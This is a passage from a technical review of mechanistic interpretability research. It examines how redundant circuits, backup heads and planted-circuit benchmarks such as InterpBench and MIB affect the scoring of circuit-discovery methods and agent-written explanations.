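Yavuz started from a popular kind of demonstration. The interpretability company Goodfire had given the language model Qwen3-32B a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", but after the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons matter or whether removing other neurons could have the same effect.

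To find out, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this type and tested them on three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question that a model could answer, he selected 12 neurons and overwrote their values with the ones they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he could test every subset.

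Changing the answer rarely required the full group of neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

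These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. Separate subsets could each change the answer in 13 of 15 cases with a gap below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger gap. This finding is exploratory because he chose the cut-off after looking at the Qwen results. Still, it makes sense because the neurons' effects roughly add up, so many different subsets can close a small gap. The number of alternatives then depends on how close the model was to changing its answer, as well as on how its neurons are organised.

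This is a small study by a single author, with at most 11 questions per model, and its subsets come from 12 neurons chosen in advance. The subsets also meet a different criterion from the IOI circuits. A researcher can change the model's answer by overwriting the neurons in a subset, whereas a circuit is supposed to produce the right answer when everything else is ablated.

A separate experiment in the same study shows that zeroing a group of neurons can affect a model much more than zeroing random ones, even when the group explains nothing about how the model chose its answer. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no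 effect. The values barely changed from one question to the next, so there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

### Backup components and routes active together

The earliest evidence of redundancy in language models is that some components compensate when others are damaged. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes models in which knocking out one attention layer makes another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that such compensation occurs across model families and sizes but is usually incomplete.

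The best-documented case is in IOI. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 small. The gap between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

A backup that does nothing until the main component fails is hard to find. In the four-component network, ablating b or d alone has no effect. Once a is removed, ablating b breaks the output, but ablating d still doesn't. Gong and colleagues built a method on this that measures each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by the increase. If we pick one of the eight backups and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method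 they tried that uses only the intact model.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups, because they are all active whenever the model runs normally. This matters for an answer key because an explanation of the model's normal behaviour should mention both routes if both are active. A dormant backup belongs only in an explanation of what the model would do after damage.

However, their main test cannot establish this. It sets about 96% of the model's edges to zero and checks whether the rest can do the task. This disturbs the model far more than knocking out three heads does, so a circuit could pass by relying on components that contribute little, or do something quite different, in the intact model. The three-edge circuit may be an example, since it produces the right name through a head that normally lowers that name's score.

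There is also some doubt about whether backups are ever dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that many of them are counterweights, which push against the main component's signal all the time. When a researcher removes the signal, they push back less, and this looks like a repair. To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the main signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal, they found that a component's contribution $C$ to the answer is close to a straight line:

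$$C(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and a negative $\gamma$ means the head is a counterweight. A dormant backup would instead stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then switch on. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the method could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The line fits only within the normal range of the signal, and other smooth curves might fit too. But if this account is right, a model can recover from damage without a spare route to the answer, and a benchmark shouldn't count every compensating head as part of an alternative circuit.

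### Which alternatives look real

The clearest sign of redundancy is that the intact model still works after losing either route but fails after losing both. In the four-component network, the output stays correct without a or without b, and fails without both. The name mover heads and their backups come close to this pattern, because the model performs well without the main heads and much worse when the backups are also removed. The heads are real alternatives in this sense even if some of them work as counterweights. The core edges also fit, since GPT-2 small still works after losing any one of them but not after losing two.

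The interchangeable edges in the copying task are probably also real alternatives, though on a smaller scale than separate circuits. The models seem to have one copying mechanism with many dispensable connections, and ACDC keeps a different selection each time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* similarly attributes variation between runs to standard methods, which often find only some of the inputs to an OR gate. On this account, runs that return {a,c} and {b,c} have each found part of {a,b,c}. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results do not establish several independent routes in the model.

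By contrast, the extremely low overlaps on IOI seem largely due to a weak test. The search that produced them rewards circuits for differing from each other and checks only which of two names scores higher. Overlap rises sharply under a stricter target. The three-edge circuit and the circuits for a single word order pass for reasons that may have little to do with how the model solves IOI. The separate groups of neurons in low-confidence answers are also weak evidence of redundancy, because a small gap is easy to close in many ways.

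Removing either entire circuit of the two IOI circuits with 4.1% overlap leaves GPT-2 small about 46% accurate, which is no better than guessing, even though over 90% of the other circuit's edges remain. This doesn't rule out redundancy, because the 96 shared edges are removed too. In the four-component network, removing {a,c} also breaks the output, even though b can fully substitute for a. A more direct experiment could settle the question by keeping the shared edges and removing only those unique to the first circuit, then only those unique to the second, and then both sets. If the model still performed the task after each of the first two removals but failed after the third, the two circuits would be real alternatives.

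## Scoring against a known answer

Nobody knows how many circuits GPT-2 small has for IOI, so when a benchmark uses this model, it's hard to tell whether an unfamiliar circuit is a mistake or a discovery. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by testing methods on models with a planted circuit, which serves as the answer key. Sharkey and colleagues list comparison with known explanations as one thing an interpretability benchmark should offer. For models without a planted circuit, researchers often use a published human analysis as the key.

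### Compiling a program into weights

The usual starting point is Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023. It turns a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do, into the weights of a transformer that runs the program. One standard program computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two components. An MLP block marks each letter with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. After "x, a, x", the marks are 1, 0 and 1, and the average is 2/3. The compiler assigns each step to a component, so benchmark designers know the circuit exactly.

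A different program for the same task gives a different answer key. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b" into transformers. One program uses a single rule for the pair, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and the current letter is "b", then combines the results. The two transformers gave identical outputs at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters. An explanation that describes two separate checks would be correct for one transformer and wrong for the other, and comparing outputs could not show which. Both keys are still valid, because each transformer contains only its own program.

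The answer key also depends on the units of description. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives a similar example with a network that detects "A" followed by "B". If the description includes an "AB" detector, the output depends on that one quantity, but if it includes only the two conditions, the output depends on their product. Both descriptions are correct, so a benchmark has to specify the units before it can mark either one wrong.

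Tracr's transformers are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features don't share dimensions as they often do in trained networks. A method that does well on them could therefore still do badly on trained models.

### Training a circuit into a network

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the known circuit but make the rest of the network more realistic. Their benchmark, *INTERPBENCH*, contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 run Tracr programs and one runs a simplified version of the IOI circuit. For each program, they use the Tracr transformer as a template and train a new transformer with up to four attention heads per layer. They assign each MLP block in the template to the corresponding block in the new network and each head to a random head in the same layer, and the remaining heads are supposed to do nothing.

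Training combines three losses. The behaviour loss simply rewards the right output. The interchange loss makes the assigned components do the same jobs as their counterparts in the template:

$$L_{\text{interchange}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the template, $N$ is the new network, and $b$ and $s$ are two inputs. $V$ is a randomly chosen component of the template, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the new network that the researchers assigned to it. The arrow means that the component takes the value it would have on $s$ while the rest of the model runs on $b$. Suppose $b$ is "x, a, a" and $s$ is "x, x, x". The right answer for $b$ is 1/3, but swapping in the marks from $s$ changes the template's answer to 1. The new network's answer must also change to 1 when its MLP block receives the value from $s$.

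This loss never touches the unassigned components, so they could still do part of the work. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened when they trained networks without a further constraint. They therefore added the strictness loss:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

$U$ is an unassigned component and $y_b$ is the right output for $b$. Training penalizes the network if swapping $U$'s value changes the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed both kinds of swap perfectly on held-out inputs. In a comparison on one task, the trained model's weights were distributed much more like an ordinarily trained network's than Tracr's were.

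Planting a circuit this way often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add models for 30 more programs. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. A benchmark built by this method therefore favours programs that are easy to train into a network.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

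Precision is the share of the returned parts that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key that the method returned. If the key for the four-component network is {a,c}, some possible answers score as follows.

| Returned circuit | Produces the right output | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,c} | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| {b,c} | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {a,d} | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {a,b,c} | Yes | 2/3 | 1 |

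The circuit {b,c} works exactly as well as {a,c}, but it gets the same score as {a,d}, which doesn't work. The only complete circuit, {a,b,c}, loses precision because it includes b.

Most discovery methods give every edge an importance score, and the user then chooses a cut-off. To avoid depending on that choice, benchmarks often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall at each cut-off against the share of edges outside the key that the method includes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the key scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average.

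AUROC has the same problem with equally good answers. Suppose a method for the four-component network ranks c first, a and b tied for second, and d last. Of the four pairs that compare a member of {a,c} with b or d, it gets three right and ties on one, for an AUROC of 0.875. It could reach an AUROC of 1 only by ranking a above b, which nothing about the network's behaviour justifies.

A method can also have a high AUROC and still produce a poor circuit. Suppose the key contains 10 of a model's 1,000 edges, and a method ranks 50 wrong edges above all 10. Its AUROC is about 0.95, but a circuit made of its top 10 edges would contain none of the key's edges.

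### What the rankings measure

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by their AUROC on the 16 main models. They tested ACDC and two versions of subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components or edges to keep. They also tested edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge and is much faster than measuring it. The fifth method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between two inputs.

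ACDC scored higher than component-level subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC result beats a randomly chosen result from that method about 74% of the time, and one from plain EAP 91% of the time. In earlier comparisons that used human-found circuits as answer keys, ACDC and subnetwork probing scored about equally well, so scoring against the planted key seems to have uncovered a real difference. ACDC's advantage over edge-level subnetwork probing was statistically significant but tiny, and it had no significant advantage over EAP-IG.

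But part of this ranking may come from how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. Subnetwork probing and EAP both depend on gradients, so they could do worse on these models than on ordinary networks.

Mueller and colleagues trained their own planted IOI model for MIB, with six layers of four heads each. A version of EAP-IG did best, with an AUROC of 0.81, and the forms of plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Exact edge patching scored only 0.28, even though it directly measures the effects that EAP estimates. Random scores got 0.44, so small differences between methods on this one model don't mean much, but 0.28 is too low to dismiss. Exact edge patching narrowly came first on MIB's faithfulness measure for IOI in GPT-2 small.

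Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. Neither reason seems sufficient, because too few examples should push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than below it, and EAP also treats edges one at a time. An AUROC of 0.28 means that an edge outside the key outranked an edge in the key in 72% of pairs. The model may rely on edges that the key leaves out, or the method's scores may not rise with importance as the AUROC calculation requires, for example if important edges get negative scores.

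### Is the planted circuit the only one?

Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks rely on the assumption that there is a single correct explanation. This assumption could be fair for a planted model, since its makers control the training. Whether it holds depends on which alternative explanations the losses rule out.

The strictness loss alone doesn't rule out much. In the four-component network with key {a,c}, replacing b has no effect because a still works, and replacing b and d together has no effect either. The network would therefore satisfy the strictness loss even though b can fully substitute for a.

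The interchange loss also requires the output to follow a when training swaps a new value into it. If b held the original value and had an equal influence, the output would sometimes follow b instead, which would raise the loss. So the two losses together discourage a second route that competes with a in normal operation. But every swapped-in value is one that a would have on some real input, and training never removes a's signal completely. A backup that takes over only when the signal is missing could therefore survive training, and {b,c} might pass a test that sets a to zero.

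The original strictness loss also misses backup behaviour, because it swaps only one unassigned component at a time. If two unassigned heads both influence the output and either one is enough, swapping one leaves the other in place, so both look inert. Gupta and colleagues changed the loss for 69 later models to discourage this. Each training step now selects each unassigned component with 50% probability and swaps all the selected ones together, so any given pair is swapped together in about a quarter of the steps.

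When Gupta and colleagues checked the 16 main models, the results depended heavily on the test. Swapping a single component outside the circuit almost never changed the output, and no component changed it more than 9% of the time. Setting a single outside component to zero sometimes had a much larger effect. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed the output 75% of the time. They say this could mean that the planted circuits are not entirely true, but they also note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

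They also replaced everything outside the planted circuit with its average value. Across the 14 models that classify their inputs, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% and was below 90% in half of them. Replacing so many components at once can push activations outside their normal range, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong. But it does mean that some of the planted circuits used as answer keys would fail a common faithfulness test. The results are better when the replacements are activations from other prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who don't assume that a reference circuit must perform best, found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that ten of the later planted circuits matched the full model's answers at least 97% of the time.

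None of this shows that the planted circuit is unique. A more direct test is to remove a known circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this test on circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four pretrained models. After a circuit with at least 85% faithfulness was removed, a second search with EAP-IG found almost nothing. This is some evidence against a backup circuit that shares no components with the first. But the second search can't find alternatives that do share a component, as {b,c} shares c with {a,c}. Repeating the search with one component banned at a time would find them.

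InterpBench does allow for one kind of difference between correct explanations. The training constrains only whole attention heads, so a head may perform its function through its queries and keys, its values, or both. Gupta and colleagues therefore count the whole head as found if a method identifies any part of it. In the IOI model, they assign each step of the circuit to an entire layer, and the training doesn't determine how the four heads in that layer divide the work. With coarser units, the benchmark marks fewer correct answers wrong, but it is a weaker test of how precise a method is.

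Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and perform only one task each. They defend the benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models is unlikely to work on a large one. The exact patching result makes this argument harder to accept, since the method failed on MIB's planted model but did well by another measure on GPT-2 small. A high score is also limited evidence that a method will work elsewhere. Bayat Makou and colleagues note the concern that results on synthetic models may not transfer to naturally trained ones, and a method that finds the only strong route through a small model may behave differently in a model with several.

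### Planting more than one answer

Benchmark designers could respond to Chen and colleagues by planting the redundancy too. They would train the four-component network so that its output is preserved when either a or b is removed, but not when both are removed or when c is removed. The answer key would then contain two correct answers, {a,c} and {b,c}. If they compare each submitted answer with the closest correct one, {b,c} gets full marks and {a,d} still gets a precision and recall of 1/2. Translation benchmarks can similarly include several reference translations.

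No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this, although several have some of what is needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses one-layer toy transformers built to contain AND, OR and "ADDER" gates, so the redundancy in the OR gate is deliberate. But the aim is to recover every input to the gate, so the answer key for the four-component network would contain only {a,b,c}, and neither {a,c} nor {b,c} would get full marks.

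*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes several programs for the same task and uses strict interchange training to build each one into networks of different shapes. The networks have two or six layers, with two to eight heads per layer. The task therefore has several known answers, but each network contains only one of them. A method that always returns the same explanation would fail, but the test would give no extra credit to a method that finds every valid explanation within a network.

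A designer who plants two routes in a network has to decide which name it should output when the routes disagree, as when a swap makes one head indicate "Mary" while the other indicates "John". This choice determines whether the heads have equal influence or one is the main component and the other its backup. Ablation avoids the conflict because it removes one signal without replacing it with a contradictory one.

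Training two circuits into a network also wouldn't guarantee that it contains no third. In the smallest models, a benchmark's makers could check by testing every subset of components. The two-layer transformer that computes the fraction of "x", for example, has at most eight attention heads and two MLP blocks, which form at most 1,024 subsets. Publishing every subset that passes, along with the ablation and tolerance used, would give a complete answer key at the level of whole components. Doing the same for edges would take far longer, because there are many more of them.

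### Human analyses as the key

Pretrained models don't come with a known answer, so researchers often take one from an earlier study. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to discover circuits, measures what share of the published components each discovered circuit contains. It argues that people found those components independently of the agents' training reward, so recovering them shows that the circuit captures the real mechanism. This agreement is useful evidence that a circuit isn't an artefact of the reward. But a circuit that leaves out some published components may still be correct, because the published circuit could be one of several correct ones.

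Published circuits may also be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues swapped activations in GPT-2 small and found that some heads outside the published IOI circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the layer 0 MLP block's activations changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the published circuit doesn't include this block because Wang and colleagues didn't study MLP blocks. A method that correctly identifies the block as important would lose precision.

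The same problems affect answer keys made of written explanations. Haklay and colleagues collected published analyses of six circuits: two for IOI in different models, and one each for comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of each circuit and could measure attention, swap activations, and check which words a component promotes. It used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. A separate step then grouped components that seemed to do the same job.

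To score the results, Haklay and colleagues gave each explanation to another model, GPT-5, which chose the best match from the human descriptions of the groups in that circuit. The first metric is the share of individual components that GPT-5 matched to the right human group. The second applies the same matching to the agent's description of each group. The third compares the groupings themselves, without using the descriptions, after pairing the agent's groups with the human ones in the most favourable way.

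The agent did fairly well on these metrics but usually didn't match the experts perfectly. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass, did about as well. The agent can't earn credit for testing its hypotheses more carefully if the answer key contains only conclusions.

Matching against a short list can also inflate scores. The year-comparison circuit has only two human groups, so random matching would be right about half the time. One group consists entirely of attention heads and the other entirely of MLP blocks, so an explanation could match the right group just by indicating the component type. The chosen key can also omit part of the circuit. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues used 18 of the 26 published heads and left out the eight backup name movers, so an agent tested with this key never has to explain the circuit's best-known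 redundancy.

### When the agent disagrees with the experts

Some disagreements with the answer key turned out to be reasonable. An earlier study had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

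The original label is still partly right. The head attends most to the previous token 42% of the time, which is probably far more than chance, and it may do so more reliably on IOI prompts. But if a benchmark accepts only "previous-token head" as correct, a more accurate description would lose points. Haklay and colleagues found similar discrepancies in the box-tracking circuit, where several heads didn't consistently do what the published analysis described.

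Agreement with the key can also be misleading, because the agent may have read the answer during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis it didn't mention recognising the task, usually avoided the published terms, and gave imperfect answers. For the box-tracking task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without any experiments.

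Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to see how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy on IOI fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Accuracy barely changed below that level, either because memory filled in what the shuffled results obscured or because enough of the real pattern remained for the agent to recover it. This experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

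Planted circuits reduce the risk of memorisation. Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench from 84 InterpBench models, leaving out the IOI ones because an agent might remember that circuit. They traced each of 163 components back to the variable it computes in the original program, then described the component and gave it one of five role labels. With their agent, the best language model chose the right label for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always answering "mapper", the most common label. Two AI judges scored the written descriptions, and their combined scores agreed substantially with human ratings.

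This key is more reliable than a published analysis because the researchers know which program the training was meant to implement. But it has only one reference description per component, so an unusual but correct description gets credit only if the judges recognise it as equivalent. The circuits are also simple, averaging about two components each, so there are few ways to divide up the work.

### Swapping heads instead of using a key

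Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no human answers. It checks whether heads that the agent puts in the same group are interchangeable in the model:

1. Take two heads from the circuit and exchange the weights that determine where they look.
2. Run the model on 40 examples and measure how much its next-word probabilities change. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
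3. Restore the weights, then exchange the ones that determine what the heads copy, and measure the change again.
4. Average the two results to get a distance between the heads, and repeat for every pair.
5. Check whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups.

The last step uses the silhouette score. For a given head, let $u$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $w$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

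$$\frac{w-u}{\max(u,w)}$$

and the score for the whole grouping is the average over heads. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and well separated, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

Haklay and colleagues report results for five of the six circuits. Random groupings had silhouette scores between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average was close to zero on most tasks, but its best grouping for the acronym circuit scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts. A key based on the experts' groups would penalise that grouping for differing from them, even though its heads are more interchangeable by this measure. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the experts. In the fifth, IOI in Pythia, there was almost no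 relationship.

The test scores only the groups, so an agent could group the right heads, describe their function incorrectly, and still get full marks. Redundancy can also make different components look interchangeable. In the four-component network, swapping a and b has no effect, which correctly suggests that they do the same job. But swapping a and d has no effect either, because b keeps the output right when d, which is idle, takes a's place. The test would therefore group d with a.

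## Scoring by faithfulness and size

Most behaviours of pretrained models have no known correct circuit to compare against, so a benchmark that covers them has to score a circuit by testing it. The usual approach favours circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour with the fewest components. This seems to allow for several correct answers, because a circuit can score well whichever components it uses. But it also favours circuits that leave out redundant routes, and the scores depend heavily on how the benchmark measures faithfulness.

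### Three tests from the IOI study

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for their IOI circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the model runs with everything outside circuit $C$ ablated, and let $M$ be the full model. The circuit passes the faithfulness test if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.

The completeness test compares the two again after knocking the same components out of both. It requires

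$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components.

The minimality test requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter, at least once some other components are gone. For each $v$, there must be a set $K$ of other components in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the four-component network, removing a from {a,b,c} changes nothing because b takes over. But if b is already gone, removing a breaks the output, so a passes the test. {a,b,c} passes all three tests, while {a,c} fails only completeness.

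A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample the sets $K$. When they knocked out random sets or whole groups of heads, the circuit and the model had similar logit differences. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets for which these differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit fails the strictest version of their completeness test.

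Their smaller circuit, which leaves out the backup heads and the negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger circuit was off by 0.46. A benchmark that scored only faithfulness and size would rank the smaller circuit higher on both. But the smaller circuit was easier to prove incomplete, because knocking out random sets or groups of heads hurt it much more than it hurt the full model.

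### From one circuit to a curve

MIB's circuit track keeps faithfulness and size but has no completeness test. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the full model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated, and $m$ is the score for the right answer minus the score for the answer that would be right on an altered prompt. A circuit with $f = 0$ has the same $m$ as the fully ablated model, and one with $f = 1$ has the same $m$ as the full model.

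MIB tests each method on circuits of ten sizes, ranging from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so that the score doesn't depend on one cut-off for edge importance. It then plots $f$ against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

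Suppose a method's circuits have $f$ = 0, 0.8, 1 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

| Range of sizes | Average $f$ | Area under $f$ | Average distance from 1 | Area between $f$ and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | CPR = 0.90 | | CMD = 0.10 |

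The two scores can disagree when a circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does. If $f$ at size 0.1 were 1.6 instead of 0.8, CPR would improve to 1.10 while CMD would worsen to 0.20. A circuit can overshoot like this by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in IOI. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding components that help the model do the task, and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) splits CPR into the areas below and above a faithfulness of 1, and finds that most of one leading method's advantage on MIB comes from overshoot. CMD is therefore the better score for judging explanations.

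Neither score is very sensitive to the difference between a small circuit and a very small one. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives the sum that MIB uses, from which each circuit's weight follows. The circuit with half of the model's edges determines 40% of the score, while all the circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer together determine about 7%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would still have a CMD of 0.014, which is among the best on the leaderboard. The IOI circuits with 4.1% overlap each contain about 4% of GPT-2 small's edges, so MIB would give little weight to a comparison between them.

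### What MIB and its shared task found

Mueller and colleagues compared discovery methods on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, using four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, several methods had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, while random circuits scored 0.75, which is what a method gets if its circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model.

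Some of the differences between methods come from the scoring rules. MIB counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits made of whole components use up their size allowance quickly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, these circuits had a CMD of 0.27 or worse. Methods also scored better when they searched with the same kind of ablation that MIB uses for scoring, which takes replacement values from altered prompts. Plain EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with this ablation and 0.29 with averages instead.

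*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the importance scores of several existing methods, which raised the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from 2.30 to 2.43, while its CMD stayed at 0.03. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, such as 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, but did worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 (0.45 against 0.09). A third team scored whole paths through the model instead of single edges, and its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method seemed to depend on the metric.

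The published scores also show that different circuits do well on the two metrics. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. One curve can't have both, because a curve with an average height of 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1. The method must have produced two sets of circuits, probably by keeping only helpful edges for CPR and any edges with large effects for CMD. MIB therefore already scores two different sets of circuits highly for one behaviour, but only because its two metrics measure different things.

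### Does the score assume a single mechanism?

The objection that benchmarks assume a single correct explanation applies only partly to a faithfulness curve. The formula for $f$ does not depend on which components a circuit contains. In the four-component network, a method that ranks the components c, a, b, d has $f$ = 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 as its circuit grows from zero components to four. Ranking them c, b, a, d gives the same curve, so {a,c} and {b,c} correctly tie.

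The ranking c, a, d, b has the same curve, even though it puts the idle component d above the spare route b. Once {a,c} has reached $f = 1$, finding b does not improve a method's score. A benchmark that scores single circuits will rank {a,c} above {a,b,c} because {a,c} is smaller.

| Circuit | $f$ | Size | Complete? | Does removing any one member break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,c} | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
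| {b,c} | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| {a,b,c} | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |
| {a,c,d} | 1 | 3 | No | No |

If we score circuits only by faithfulness and size, the one complete circuit in the table ties with {a,c,d}, which contains a useless component and misses a useful one.

The last column uses a different kind of minimality from the one Wang and colleagues used. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this second kind into a statistical test. They remove one edge at a time from a circuit and measure how much its performance changes. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and remove an edge from that path. If removing the circuit's own edge changes performance no more than removing the edge from the random path, they call the circuit's edge unnecessary. In the four-component network, a test of this kind would reject {a,b,c},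 because the circuit still works after losing either a or b alone.

Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about 20% of the edges in the published IOI circuit with little effect, and about 50% in a published circuit for comparing years. Some of these edges may be useless. But the IOI circuit also includes the eight backup heads, and removing edges one at a time will tend to make those heads look unnecessary. A benchmark that used this test could therefore penalize a circuit for including the redundancy that completeness requires.

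Shi and colleagues' independence test comes closer to assuming a single mechanism. They remove the circuit from the model and check whether the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. If a simpler network needed only a or b, without c, {a} would be one of two correct minimal answers. But if the network's performance varied from prompt to prompt, {a} would fail the test, because the remaining route through b would do well and badly on the same prompts as the full network. *MechRL* similarly requires that ablating a circuit from the full model should make the behaviour collapse. These tests are better suited to evaluating the union of all the routes than any single route.

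The published IOI and year-comparison circuits failed the strict tests of independence, minimality, and equivalence (whether the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often). Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three, perhaps partly because compiled programs have little redundancy. The IOI circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the full model, so the failures don't mean that the published circuits are arbitrary.

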